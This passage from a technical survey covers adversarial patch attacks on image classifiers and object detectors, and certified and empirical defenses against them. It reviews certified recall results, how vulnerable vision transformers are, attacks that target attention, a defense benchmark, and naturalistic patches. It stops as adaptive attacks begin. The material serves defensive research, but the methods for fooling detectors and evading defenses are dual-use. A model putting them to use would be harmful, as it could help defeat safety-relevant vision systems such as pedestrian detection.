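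An adaptive attacker might try to get a good box discarded by making the detector report a decoy in the complete image. But the decoy has to cover more than 60% of the good box, so it has to cover part of the pedestrian too. Let m be a box that the detector finds on a partial image without the patch, and let |m \ b| be the area of m that lies outside the true box b. Any decoy that removes m covers more than this share of the object:

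(0.6 |m| − |m \ b|) / |b|

If this value exceeds T, the object is safe from a patch in that position. The third step can't undo this, because it only makes boxes larger. To certify the object, Xiang and colleagues look for such a box m for every patch position the threat model allows.

### A patch beside a pedestrian

In the 620 × 465 picture, the vertical lines are at columns 20, 40, 60 and so on, and the horizontal ones are at rows 15, 30, 45 and so on. In this example, the pedestrian occupies columns 300 to 359 and rows 100 to 279. A square patch covering 1% of the picture measures about 54 × 54 pixels. If it occupies columns 230 to 283, there is a 16-pixel gap between it and the pedestrian.

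The line at column 300 separates the two. When ObjectSeeker blanks out everything to its left, the patch is gone and the whole pedestrian is still visible. Suppose the detector then draws a "person" box that is 6 columns too wide. It contains 66 × 180 = 11,880 pixels, of which 1,080 lie outside the true box of 10,800. The guaranteed share is

(0.6 × 11,880 − 1,080) / 10,800 = 0.56

The output therefore contains a "person" box that covers more than 56% of the pedestrian, whatever the attacker prints on the patch. Doubling the patch's width by extending it further to the left would not change this guarantee, because the patch would still be entirely to the left of column 300.

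If the patch is instead on the pedestrian's body, at columns 303 to 356 and rows 150 to 203, blanking it out along any vertical line also removes the whole pedestrian. The horizontal line at row 150 can leave the head and shoulders visible, and the one at row 210 can leave the lowest 70 rows, which show the legs. If the detector recognizes a person from the legs alone and draws an exact box around them, the guaranteed share is 0.6 × 4,200/10,800, or 23%. If it recognizes a person in neither part, the pedestrian has no certificate.

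### How many objects the two detectors certify

The table compares both defenses on YOLOR against a square patch covering 1% of the image, with T = 0. Without a defense, clean AP was 94.3 on VOC, 70.3 on COCO and 93.2 on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. The last three columns give certified recall in percent, at settings where the defended detector finds 80% of objects on clean VOC and KITTI images and 60% on COCO. Because DetectorGuard doesn't guarantee an object's class, Xiang and colleagues also tested a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores class.

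| Test set | Defense | Clean AP | Far patch | Close patch | Patch over object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, any class | 93.2 | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 |
| VOC | ObjectSeeker, correct class | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO | ObjectSeeker, any class | 69.8 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |
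| COCO | ObjectSeeker, correct class | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker, any class | 93.0 | 82.6 | 49.0 | 10.3 |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker, correct class | 92.9 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 |

ObjectSeeker certifies far more objects than DetectorGuard, even when the guarantee also covers the object's class. It also never raises an alarm, while DetectorGuard raised false alarms on 5.2% of clean VOC images in this test.

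The last column matters most for someone who wears or carries a patch. Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall was the same against patches over the object as against patches in every possible position, so patches over the object are the hardest to defend against. For 82% of VOC objects, there is no proof that ObjectSeeker would still detect the object with the correct class when a patch is over it.

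The result for far patches on KITTI exceeds the 80% of objects the detector finds on clean images. This is possible because a certificate at T = 0 requires only some overlap, while the clean test requires an IoU above 0.5.

Certified recall at higher thresholds measures how much of each object the certificates protect. Averaged over thresholds, certified recall on VOC is about 34.5% for far patches, 25.7% for close ones and 4.35% for patches over the object. The guaranteed share of an object cannot exceed 0.6, so the highest possible averages are 35.3%, 28.0% and 10.8%. Certificates against far and close patches therefore usually guarantee nearly as much of the object as the method allows, but those against patches over the object often guarantee only a small part.

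Xiang and colleagues also built a version of ObjectSeeker that guarantees an IoU above 0.5, but only against patches far from the object. With YOLOR, it certified 48.3% of VOC objects and 37.8% of COCO objects. They say this guarantee is much harder to achieve against closer patches. ObjectSeeker was still one of the two certified defenses in Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark.

### False objects and wrong classes

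Neither detector has a guarantee against appearing attacks. If a patch makes the ordinary detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, DetectorGuard's classifier may correctly label the area as background. DetectorGuard treats this mismatch as an object the classifier missed and keeps the false box. ObjectSeeker also keeps every box from the complete image, and it can output a false box that comes from only one partial image.

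Xiang and Mittal suggest an empirical defense that checks each reported box with a robust classifier and drops the box if the classifier sees only background. When the patch fills most of the box, the classifier may still report an object. They consider this acceptable because the box at least shows where the patch is, but that does little to help a car that brakes for the box.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee of the correct class is also limited. It ensures that a "stop sign" box is on the list, but an attacker may be able to add a "speed limit" box in the same place.

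### PatchDEMUX and images with several labels

A multi-label classifier lists the kinds of object in an image without locating or counting them, so a certificate doesn't need a rule about overlap. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each of the 80 classes in COCO as a separate yes-or-no classification and applies PatchCleanser's double masking to each. The network makes all 80 predictions in one pass, so the defense takes about as long as PatchCleanser does for a single label.

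To find the worst case, PatchDEMUX assumes that an attacker can turn every uncertified answer into a wrong one. Let TP be the number of classes that are present and certified, FN the number that are present but uncertified, and FP the number that are absent and uncertified. Then

certified precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  certified recall = TP / (TP + FN)

No patch within the threat model can reduce the actual precision or recall below these values. Because it bounds precision, PatchDEMUX also limits how many false labels an attacker can add, which the certified detectors do not.

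Assuming that an attacker can remove every uncertified label is too pessimistic if there is only one patch. Suppose an image contains a dog, a bicycle and people, and none of the three labels has a certificate. A patch in the lower left could remove "dog" and "bicycle", and one near the top could remove "people", but no single patch position could remove all three. At least one label must remain, so certified recall is 1/3 instead of 0. To compute this tighter bound, PatchDEMUX records the positions where each label is vulnerable and finds the position where the most labels are vulnerable.

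On COCO, against patches covering 2% of the image, PatchDEMUX reached 56.0% certified precision at 50% certified recall, compared with 51.0% without this refinement. With the refinement, if 100 labels apply across a set of images, the classifier finds at least 50 of them and adds at most about 39 false ones. Precision was 95.7% at 25% certified recall and 26.4% at 75%. Certified average precision across all recall levels was 44.9%.

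The defense lowered clean AP on COCO from 91.1 to 85.3, and its guaranteed performance is much lower than its ordinary performance. Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap to PatchCleanser's masks, which can hide the many small objects in COCO. On PASCAL VOC, clean AP was 92.6 and certified AP was 56.0.

### Segmentation

A defense for a segmentation network can certify each pixel's class separately. Demasked smoothing, which Yatsura and colleagues published in 2023, is a certified defense for segmentation.

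The share of certified pixels is a poor guide to safety if the important objects are small. The pedestrian in the earlier example covers less than 4% of the picture, so a defense could certify 96% of the pixels without certifying any on the pedestrian. The definition must also specify the correct class for pixels under the patch, since the camera records a printed board there instead of the object behind it.

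## Whether vision transformers resist patches better than convolutional networks

Several of the certified defenses described above work best when built on a vision transformer. Without a defense, though, a vision transformer is usually easier to fool with a small patch than a convolutional network of similar size. The two findings are compatible because a certified defense runs the transformer on many versions of the image that contain no part of the patch.

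A standard vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 tokens of 16 × 16 pixels, and attention lets each token influence all the others from the first layer. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a region's influence spreads more slowly.

### Early evidence in favour of transformers

In 2021, several teams reported that vision transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) cites three such studies. One explanation was that attention combines information from the entire image, so a disturbance in one place has little effect. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the advantage for faint noise over the whole image. Under one such attack, the small transformer DeiT-S kept 53.7% accuracy, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50.

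Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested damage to individual tokens. They paired each transformer with a ResNet of similar size and trained both identically, so their clean accuracy was similar. In one test, they applied natural corruptions such as noise or blur to randomly chosen tokens. In the other, they used LaVAN's method to optimize a separate adversarial pattern for each image, with up to 10,000 steps, and placed it exactly over one or more tokens. The table gives each network's fooling rate, which is the percentage of images it then got wrong among those both networks had originally classified correctly.

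| Network | 32 tokens corrupted | 160 tokens corrupted | 1 adversarial token | 2 adversarial tokens | 4 adversarial tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 43.4 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 22.1 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 56.4 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 35.8 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 100 |

The transformers handled natural corruption better than the convolutional networks did, but adversarial patches much worse. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A blurred token receives little attention and so has little effect on the output, but an attacker can design a token that receives a great deal. Robustness to natural corruption is therefore poor evidence of robustness to patches.

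### Attacks aimed at attention

Patch-Fool, an attack by Fu and colleagues, exploits this directly. It finds the token that the others attend to most, then optimizes that token's pixels both to cause a wrong answer and to draw more attention. These two aims can conflict. When the team simply added the two objectives, the larger transformer DeiT-B kept 63.5% accuracy against one adversarial token, compared with 22.1% when the attack ignored attention. Removing the conflicting part of the attention gradient lowered accuracy to 19.0%. Testing with only the simple sum would have made the transformer look fairly robust.

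When the attention term was left out, so that both kinds of network faced a similar attack, one adversarial token reduced accuracy to 6.3% for DeiT-S and 24.0% for ResNet-50. But the largest pair was almost level, with DeiT-B at 22.1% and ResNet-152 at 22.6%. A clear gap appeared between these two only with two tokens, which reduced DeiT-B to 1.3% and ResNet-152 to 7.4%.

*Give Me Your Attention* explains why ordinary attacks can underestimate how vulnerable vision transformers are to patches. An attacker's gradient reaches the patch through both the content of the tokens and the attention weights. In trained transformers, the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times weaker, so it has mostly little effect on the optimization. The paper's attack instead optimizes the patch to score a high match with the other tokens. It uses the scores before they are converted into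 attention weights, because that conversion flattens the gradient.

The next table shows accuracy in percent on 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner. Momentum is a standard refinement that averages successive gradients.

| Attack | ResNet50 | DeiT-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 82.0 | 85.0 |
| Ordinary gradient attack | 55.1 | 36.0 | 13.5 |
| With momentum | 49.0 | 16.8 | 3.1 |
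| With momentum and the attention term | – | 13.1 | 0.1 |

The transformers did worse even before the attack targeted attention, and adding momentum to the attack hurt both of them more than adding the attention term did. However, putting the patch in the corner makes the ResNet look more robust than it is. Gu and colleagues found that patches fool a ResNet most often near the centre of the image, even when the object is in a corner, whereas a transformer is about equally vulnerable everywhere. *Give Me Your Attention* acknowledges that a central patch might hurt the ResNet more.

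### Alignment, patch size and training

All these patches fit the token grid exactly. When Gu and colleagues placed a patch of the same size at random, so that it usually covered parts of several tokens, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. They report that the transformer was still more vulnerable than the ResNet.

Moving a finished patch has a much greater effect. A pattern optimized for one token fooled DeiT-small on about 8% of images after a shift of exactly 16 pixels, but on fewer than 0.3% after a shift of one pixel. Someone wearing a printed patch can't control its position in the image that precisely. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) therefore set out to make patches that work without alignment.

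Alignment matters less for larger patches, because a square at least 31 pixels wide completely covers at least one 16-pixel token wherever it lands. The usual 32 × 32 patch in certified-defense research is large enough, although the attacker still needs a pattern that works at different offsets. At about that size, neither network is safe without a defense, so the comparison between them also loses most of its practical importance. Four adversarial tokens fooled ResNet50 on 87.2% of images and DeiT-small on all of them.

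Which architecture resists better also depends on how much the attacker can change each pixel. Fu and colleagues attacked a single token and limited the change to each of its pixels. With a limit of 8/255, the transformer DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. With a limit of 128/255, DeiT-S kept 14.5% and ResNet-50 kept 24.6%. The second result is more relevant to physical patches, because an attacker can print strong colours.

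For faint patches, the two studies disagree. Gu and colleagues found DeiT-tiny more vulnerable than ResNet18 even when pixel changes were limited to about 8/255, with a fooling rate of 11.2% compared with 2.9%. Fu and colleagues found the transformer of the same size more robust. The disagreement could be because Fu and colleagues used the networks' official weights, which come from different training procedures, or because they attacked the most influential position in each image.

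Training can have an effect this large. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 with weight standardization, a common technique for stabilizing training, and a patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalization raised the patch's success rate to 71.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. ViT-B and DeiT-B in the table above share an architecture and differ mainly in training, yet their accuracy under the strongest attack differs by 13 points. The matched comparison by Gu and colleagues is therefore the best evidence that the architecture itself makes a difference.

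They also traced the weakness to global attention rather than the use of tokens. Mixer, a network that uses tokens but no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet50's. Swin, a transformer whose tokens attend only to others in the same local window, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. LeViT, which combines convolution and attention, fell in between.

These results don't establish how the two kinds of network compare against printed patches. The main tests used digital images and a new pattern for each image, and Gu and colleagues found that a patch made for one image hardly worked on others. *Give Me Your Attention* reports that some earlier studies found transformers more robust against universal patches.

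### Reducing the weakness

Gu and colleagues propose dividing all matching scores by a temperature T greater than 1 before converting them to weights. In the earlier example with nine tokens, setting T = 2 would reduce the attention on a patch that raised its score by 5 from about 95% to 60%. They report better robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but if an attacker can raise the score by 10, the patch will again receive about 95% of the attention.

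Training against faint noise also raised the accuracy of DeiT-Ti, the smallest transformer in the Patch-Fool tests, from 4.0% to 22.5% against one adversarial token, nearly matching the 23.5% of a ResNet-18 trained the same way. Against two tokens, the transformer was again well behind, at 6.3% compared with the ResNet-18's 11.6%.

An operator could instead try to detect the attack. *ViTGuard* (2024) presents two versions of a detector for attacks on vision transformers. One separated Patch-Fool images from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.994, but the other scored 0.780. Three existing detectors designed for faint noise scored between 0.668 and 0.828.

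### Transformer-based object detectors

DETR passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, which finds the objects. *Give Me Your Attention* tested it on 100 COCO images with a 64 × 64 patch near one corner, covering less than 0.64% of each image. To measure the effect on the rest of the scene, the team ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch.

An ordinary attack reduced AP from 53.0 to 34.9 for the version built on ResNet-50 and from 54.4 to 31.8 for the one built on ResNet-101, which suggests that the two are similarly robust. Adding the attention term to the attack reduced AP to 21.0 and 2.1, respectively. The larger version was therefore far more vulnerable than the smaller one, a difference that was barely visible under the ordinary attack.

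The experiment did not include a purely convolutional detector, so the PBCAT tests by Li and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. With ordinary training, the transformer-based DN-DETR scored far below both convolutional detectors against a square patch, but PBCAT training brought it almost level with FCOS. These detectors differ in much besides attention, so the gaps can't be attributed to attention alone. The results do show that a transformer-based detector can gain a great deal from training on patches.

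### Smoothed vision transformers

In a certified defense, the network has to recognize an object when much of the image is missing. De-randomized smoothing is an extreme case, because each vote is based on one narrow strip of the image. A convolutional network has to process the blank pixels too, since its filters slide over a complete grid. A transformer accepts any number of tokens, each encoded with its position, so the defense can drop the blank ones.

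Salman and colleagues used this property to build smoothed vision transformers. A strip 19 pixels wide usually touches two of the 14 columns of tokens, so 28 of the 196 tokens remain after the blank ones are dropped. Dropping them barely changes accuracy. The computation needed to compare tokens with one another grows with the square of their number, so it falls to 1/49, and most of the remaining computation falls to 1/7.

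The table compares networks of roughly similar size on ImageNet, pairing ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) with ViT-S (22 million) and Wide ResNet-101-2 (126 million) with ViT-B (86 million). Accuracy is in percent, certified accuracy is for patches covering 2% of the image, and time is for 1,024 images.

| Network and strips | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 19 pixels | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
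| ViT-S, 19 pixels | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2, 19 pixels | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37 pixels | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, 19 pixels, every tenth strip | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

In both pairs, the transformer had at least 10 points higher certified accuracy and ran more than ten times as fast. Using only every tenth strip lowered certified accuracy by 1.4 points and made the defense about ten times faster again. The defended ViT-B is then only about five times slower than an undefended ResNet-50, which takes 0.67 seconds. The comparison was also fair to the ResNets, because Salman and colleagues stopped training them before they overfitted to the strips, which raised ResNet-50's certified accuracy above the 14.0% that Levine and Feizi had published.

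### ECViT and a result in the other direction

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces ECViT, a method that trains a transformer to work from strips of an image. Training has three stages, each hiding more of the image until only one strip is left, and the network must predict features of some of the hidden surroundings. ECViT also restricts attention to tokens in the same strip, so it can process several neighbouring strips in a single pass. With strips 37 pixels wide, this reduces the passes needed from 224 to 37.

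ECViT reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against 2% patches, and took 40.5 seconds to process 1,024 images. With the same strips but without the special training, ViT-B reached only 31.9% certified accuracy, compared with 36.7% for ResNeXt101, a convolutional network of almost the same size. Salman and colleagues had found the transformer ahead, as did Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, by 70.8% to 60.7% against 4 × 4 patches.

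The ImageNet result probably reflects a poorly trained ViT-B more than an advantage of convolution. With 19-pixel strips, ViT-B's certified accuracy was 28.7% in this study and 38.3% in the other, which used different starting weights and training settings. Compared with the better ViT-B, ECViT's gain is about 3 points instead of 10. With the more precise vote count that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2025, an ordinary vision transformer had almost the same certified accuracy as ECViT, but its clean accuracy was about 8 points lower.

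The speed advantage depends on dropping tokens. Without it, ViT-S took 87.1 seconds in tests by Chen and colleagues, longer than the 69.0 seconds ResNet-50 took.

### Transformers with masks

Transformers also do well with defenses that mask possible patch positions, even though these leave most of the image visible and the network has less missing information to cope with. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was about nine points higher with a vision transformer than with a ResNet, although the transformer was only 2.5 points more accurate without a defense. ResMLP, which has no attention, did about as well as the ResNet. This fits the idea that attention helps a network ignore missing regions, just as it helps with naturally corrupted ones.

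ViP applies one-mask agreement to a transformer, but its certificate compares the masked predictions with the network's unmasked prediction instead of the correct label. According to Zhou and colleagues, ViP's certified accuracy against 2% patches was 9.1 points below its clean accuracy. They also point out that the rule offers no protection when the network's original prediction was wrong and triggered an alarm. In that case, an attacker could use the patch to suppress the alarm while keeping the wrong label.

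The choice of network can matter much less under a different alarm rule. In the HiCert tests with 16-pixel patches, the transformer's lead over the ResNet shrank from 7.8 points under one-mask agreement to 1.4 under HiCert. HiCert's extra certificates come with more false alarms, so the near tie doesn't mean the two networks would be equally useful in practice.

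## Whether every effective patch leaves a detectable trace

A defense that finds and removes patches can only work if every effective patch differs measurably from the harmless things in the scene. Such a difference is plausible because, as *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) points out, an attacker who controls only a small area has to change its pixels much more strongly than one who can alter the whole image. *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that patches "inevitably" introduce statistical anomalies, even if they look natural.

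A patch can change an image strongly without looking unusual. A picture of a dog on a plain grey coat changes almost every pixel it covers, but such pictures are common on clothing. A defense would have to distinguish a picture of a dog designed as an attack from an ordinary one. Nobody has proved that this is always possible, so the evidence has to come from tests.

### The 2025 patch-defense benchmark

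Zheng and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. Earlier results were hard to compare because the papers used different attacks, patch placements and settings. The benchmark covers 11 defenses (nine empirical and two certified), 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. Eight attacks produced a patch for every detector (88 types in all), and the other five added six more. The team pasted each of the 94 types into 1,000 images from Inria and COCO. In the hiding attacks, every person in the image carries a patch.

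The patches are less varied than one would expect from these numbers. The 13 attacks come from ten papers, and three of the attacks are versions of T-SEA. The two main naturalistic attacks both use a picture of a dog.

The table shows how well the detectors found people under hiding attacks. The attacker had full access to the detector but optimized the patch without accounting for the defense. The last column gives the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector. On clean images without a defense, mean AP was 92.70.

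| Defense | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| Segment and Complete | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The worst results of the three leading defenses differ by up to 15 points. Eight of the nine defenses did worst on DDETR, a transformer-based detector whose AP was only 4.56 without a defense. The ninth, PAD, did worst on CenterNet.

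The best defense also depends on the detector. NAPGuard had the highest mean AP on five detectors, NutNet on four and PAD on two. On YOLOv7, which the patches harmed least, NutNet lowered mean AP from 65.14 to 63.66.

NAPGuard (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had an advantage in this comparison because seven of the eight attacks used to build its dataset also appear in the benchmark. NutNet and PAD reached similar scores without training on any adversarial patches, which is better evidence that patches have something in common.

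### Accurate masks and good protection

NutNet protected the detectors best, although its masks were only average. Against T-SEA patches, four defenses had similar IoU between their masks and the true patches but very different gains in AP.

| Defense | Mask IoU, percent | Gain in AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 18.1 | 31.5 |
| Segment and Complete | 21.2 | 12.2 |
| Ad-YOLO | 22.4 | 19.7 |
| PAD | 23.9 | 37.0 |

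IoU falls both when a mask covers background and when it misses part of the patch, so masks with very different effects can have the same IoU. For a patch of 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of background has an IoU of 1,000/4,000, or 25%. A mask that covers only 250 of the patch's pixels and no background also has an IoU of 25%. The first mask removes the whole attack, while the second leaves three quarters of the patch in place.

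Zheng and colleagues found that PAD often marks large areas of background, while Segment and Complete tends to produce smaller masks. They therefore prefer to judge a defense by the average precision (AP) of the attacked object, although AP does not reflect many of the false alarms that SATED was designed to reduce.

### Naturalistic patches

The defenses appear to do badly against naturalistic patches. Zheng and colleagues tested GNAP, which makes its patches with a generative adversarial network (an older type of image generator), and DM-NAP, the diffusion-based attack from *Diffusion to Confusion*. NutNet raised AP by only 7.0 points against GNAP, compared with 38.4 against the patch by Thys and colleagues. NAPGuard raised it by 7.8 points against GNAP and 40.5 against the Thys patch.

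The two naturalistic patch attacks did much less harm than the other three in this comparison. Without a defense, AP was 71 to 73 under the naturalistic patches and 34 to 44 under the others. Because the naturalistic patches removed only about 20 points, a defense could not have restored 40.

A fairer measure is the share of the lost AP that each defense restored. The table shows this share, calculated from the benchmark's figures with the clean mean of 92.70 as the baseline. The TC-EGA attack generates a clothing texture, which the benchmark applies as a patch.

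| Attack | AP, no defense | AP lost | Segment and Complete | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.9 | 58.8 | 31% | 69% | 65% | 59% |
| T-SEA | 36.6 | 56.1 | 22% | 76% | 56% | 66% |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | 48.3 | 30% | 49% | 74% | 59% |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | 21.5 | 1% | 13% | 47% | 62% |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 19.2 | 0% | 40% | 37% | 50% |

PAD restored nearly as large a share of the loss against the naturalistic patches as against the others. NutNet did somewhat worse, and Segment and Complete restored almost nothing. The table probably understates how well the defenses handle naturalistic patches. These patches cause a smaller loss, and a larger share of it comes from covering part of the person, which even a perfect mask can't undo.

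These figures also cast doubt on the undefended mean of 30.74 in the main results. The five attacks average 51.9 without a defense and 76.5 with NutNet. The NutNet average matches the main results almost exactly, but the undefended average is much higher, so the two undefended figures can't be averages over the same tests. NutNet's average gain on these attacks is about 25 points, while the main results imply 46. This discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking of the defenses.

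Naturalistic patches can also be much stronger than they were in the benchmark. When Wang and colleagues tested GNAP and DM-NAP on five detectors, mean AP without a defense was between 20 and 29, lower than under most of their ordinary patches. The difference from the benchmark may come from the size of the patches or the choice of images. The defenses helped a great deal in these tests. On YOLOv3 under GNAP, for example, PAD raised mean AP from 22.5 to 65.4, and the team's own defense, APEX, raised it to 78.6.

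APEX looks for low mutual information and abrupt edges, and it searches only around boxes that the detector gives at least a low confidence of containing a person. Its recall was 75–82% for ordinary patches and 62–71% for naturalistic ones, counting a patch as located if the IoU exceeded 0.5. PAD's recall for the naturalistic patches was 40–48%. APEX's results are good, but they don't show that patches "inevitably" leave a detectable trace. Roughly a third of the naturalistic patches either left no trace that APEX could use or left one too faint for an accurate mask.

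### The dispute over high frequencies

High frequencies in an image are its fine details, such as sharp edges and grain. Research on faint perturbations had found that their harmful part lies mainly in the high frequencies, and Wu, Wang and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume the same of patches. They compared clean images with images carrying either the patch by Thys and colleagues or a GNAP patch. The high frequencies of the GNAP images were closer to those of the clean images than the high frequencies of the Thys images were, and they took this as the reason naturalistic patches are hard to detect.

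They then trained NAPGuard on both the original images and sharpened copies, so that the surroundings would have as much fine detail as the patch. AP for locating DM-NAP patches rose from 54.5 to 98.6, and for GNAP patches from 68.0 to 88.0. The training clearly worked on their dataset, but adding sharpened copies also makes the training images more varied, so the improvement doesn't prove the explanation.

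Zheng and colleagues dispute this explanation. They measured the frequencies of five kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between the naturalistic ones and the rest. They blame the training data instead. They measured similarity with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike.

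Among patches made to fool Faster R-CNN, the three ordinary kinds were 57 to 75 apart from one another, but 149 to 173 from the naturalistic kinds. Naturalistic patches would therefore be unlike the examples used to train a defense on ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues had already made a similar point when they designed NutNet, attributing poor generalization to defenses' dependence on the types of patch they were trained on.

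The TC-EGA patch made for YOLOv2 is an exception that supports this explanation. It doesn't look natural, but its distance from the other ordinary patches was 142 to 163. With NAPGuard, AP was only 47.5 under this patch, lower than the 55.9 under DM-NAP. The GNAP patch for YOLOv2 fits the explanation less well, because its distance from two of the ordinary patches was only 90 to 97.

On Faster R-CNN, naturalistic patches were 156 to 159 from clean images, further than any of the ordinary patches, so they don't evade detection by resembling the scene. But a harmless picture of a dog would probably also be far from a street scene, so a defense can't use this distance to distinguish adversarial pictures of dogs from harmless ones.

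The wavelet measurements behind Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD) may seem to contradict the benchmark. Zhang, Chang and colleagues made five patches with each of two attacks and compared them with 16 random regions of clean pedestrian photographs. Both kinds of patch had clearly stronger contrast than the clean regions at the five finest of six scales.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. ASD's designers compared patches with clean regions, and neither attack had to produce a natural-looking pattern. Zheng and colleagues mainly compared naturalistic patches with other patches. Both kinds of patch could have more fine detail than the average clean region while differing little from each other. The findings would conflict only if patches had no more fine detail than clean regions, and the benchmark is ambiguous on this point. Zheng and colleagues disagree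 more directly with NAPGuard, although they examined the patches and Wu, Wang and colleagues examined whole images.

If naturalistic patches have unusually strong contrast, ASD should find them. ASD scored between 89.6 and 92.7 against five ready-made naturalistic patches when used with its adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. But Zhang, Chang and colleagues don't report a score for the same detector without ASD, so the patches may have been weak.

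A successful attack also doesn't need strong contrast. *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) presents a detector based on high frequencies and reports "almost *natural*" adversarial examples that bypassed its wavelet-based scheme.

The clearest example is the adaptive attack on ASD that kept the pattern within a narrow band of brightness. Although the pattern had less contrast than clean regions, it greatly reduced the AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN with ASD, but it did little harm to the adversarially trained version. A patch with no unusual contrast can therefore fool a fragile detector, while against a hardened one the attacker needs a stronger and more visible pattern.

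### Training on more kinds of patch

If the training data is the problem, more varied data should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defenses on their own collection, leaving out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, and tested the defenses on new images. The table shows average precision (AP) before and after retraining.

| Attack | Segment and Complete | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
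| T-SEA | 51.8 → 71.6 | 66.6 → 72.5 | 83.6 → 86.3 |
| GNAP | 70.0 → 76.9 | 72.9 → 78.5 | 79.0 → 85.4 |
| DM-NAP | 68.5 → 76.5 | 69.3 → 76.8 | 71.4 → 85.7 |
| AdvCloak (unseen) | 4.17 → 71.29 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 52.2 → 73.2 |
| AdvTshirt (unseen) | 34.3 → 64.5 | 8.2 → 37.5 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Retraining improved every result, by 15.09 points on average across these attacks and two others. Segment and Complete's gain of 67 points against AdvCloak was by far the largest, and without it the average would be 12.5 points.

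Most of that gain didn't require such a large collection. Segment and Complete already reached an AP of 63.2 against AdvCloak when trained on NAPGuard's much smaller dataset, again without the two test attacks. The larger collection made more difference against AdvTshirt, raising AP from 45.1 to 64.5. More data of the wrong kind can also hurt. NAPGuard's AP against AdvCloak fell from 52.2 to 43.9 after it was trained on APRICOT's photographs of printed patches.

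These results support the training-data explanation but don't test its hardest case, because neither of the unseen attacks makes naturalistic patches and the training data included both GNAP and DM-NAP. A defense that has learned to find adversarial patches that look like dogs might still miss one that looks like a flower.

### Printed patches

For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of the patches and took 540 frames with a phone at three distances, five light levels and angles from −90° to 90°. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from about 60 close to the camera to 85 at nine metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and improved the defenses.

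The defenses did worst when the patch was within about 30° of facing the camera, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. The attack should be strongest at those angles because the camera captures the pattern most clearly, while from the side the patch may do little harm even if the defense misses it. The lower AP therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patch is harder to find from the front.

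The team concluded that defenses that work well against digital patches generally work well against printed ones too. PAD was the exception, and many other defenses overtook it on printed patches. It still found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too.

The 540 frames cover 30 patches, which leaves only 18 frames per patch for 15 combinations of distance and light and the whole range of angles. That is enough to show broad trends, but not enough for an operator to estimate how often a particular defense would miss a particular printed patch.

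## Whether a defense survives an attacker who knows it

In the benchmark results above, the attacker optimized the patch against the detector and ignored the defense. An attacker who learns which defense a camera uses can optimize the next patch against both. Researchers test for this by attempting such attacks themselves. A successful attack proves that a defense can fail, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the researchers didn't attack well enough.

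### Optimizing through the defense

Let g be the defense's processing of the image and f the model behind it. An adaptive attacker looks for a pattern δ that defeats the two together:

maximize over δ: E [ L(f(g(x')), y) ]

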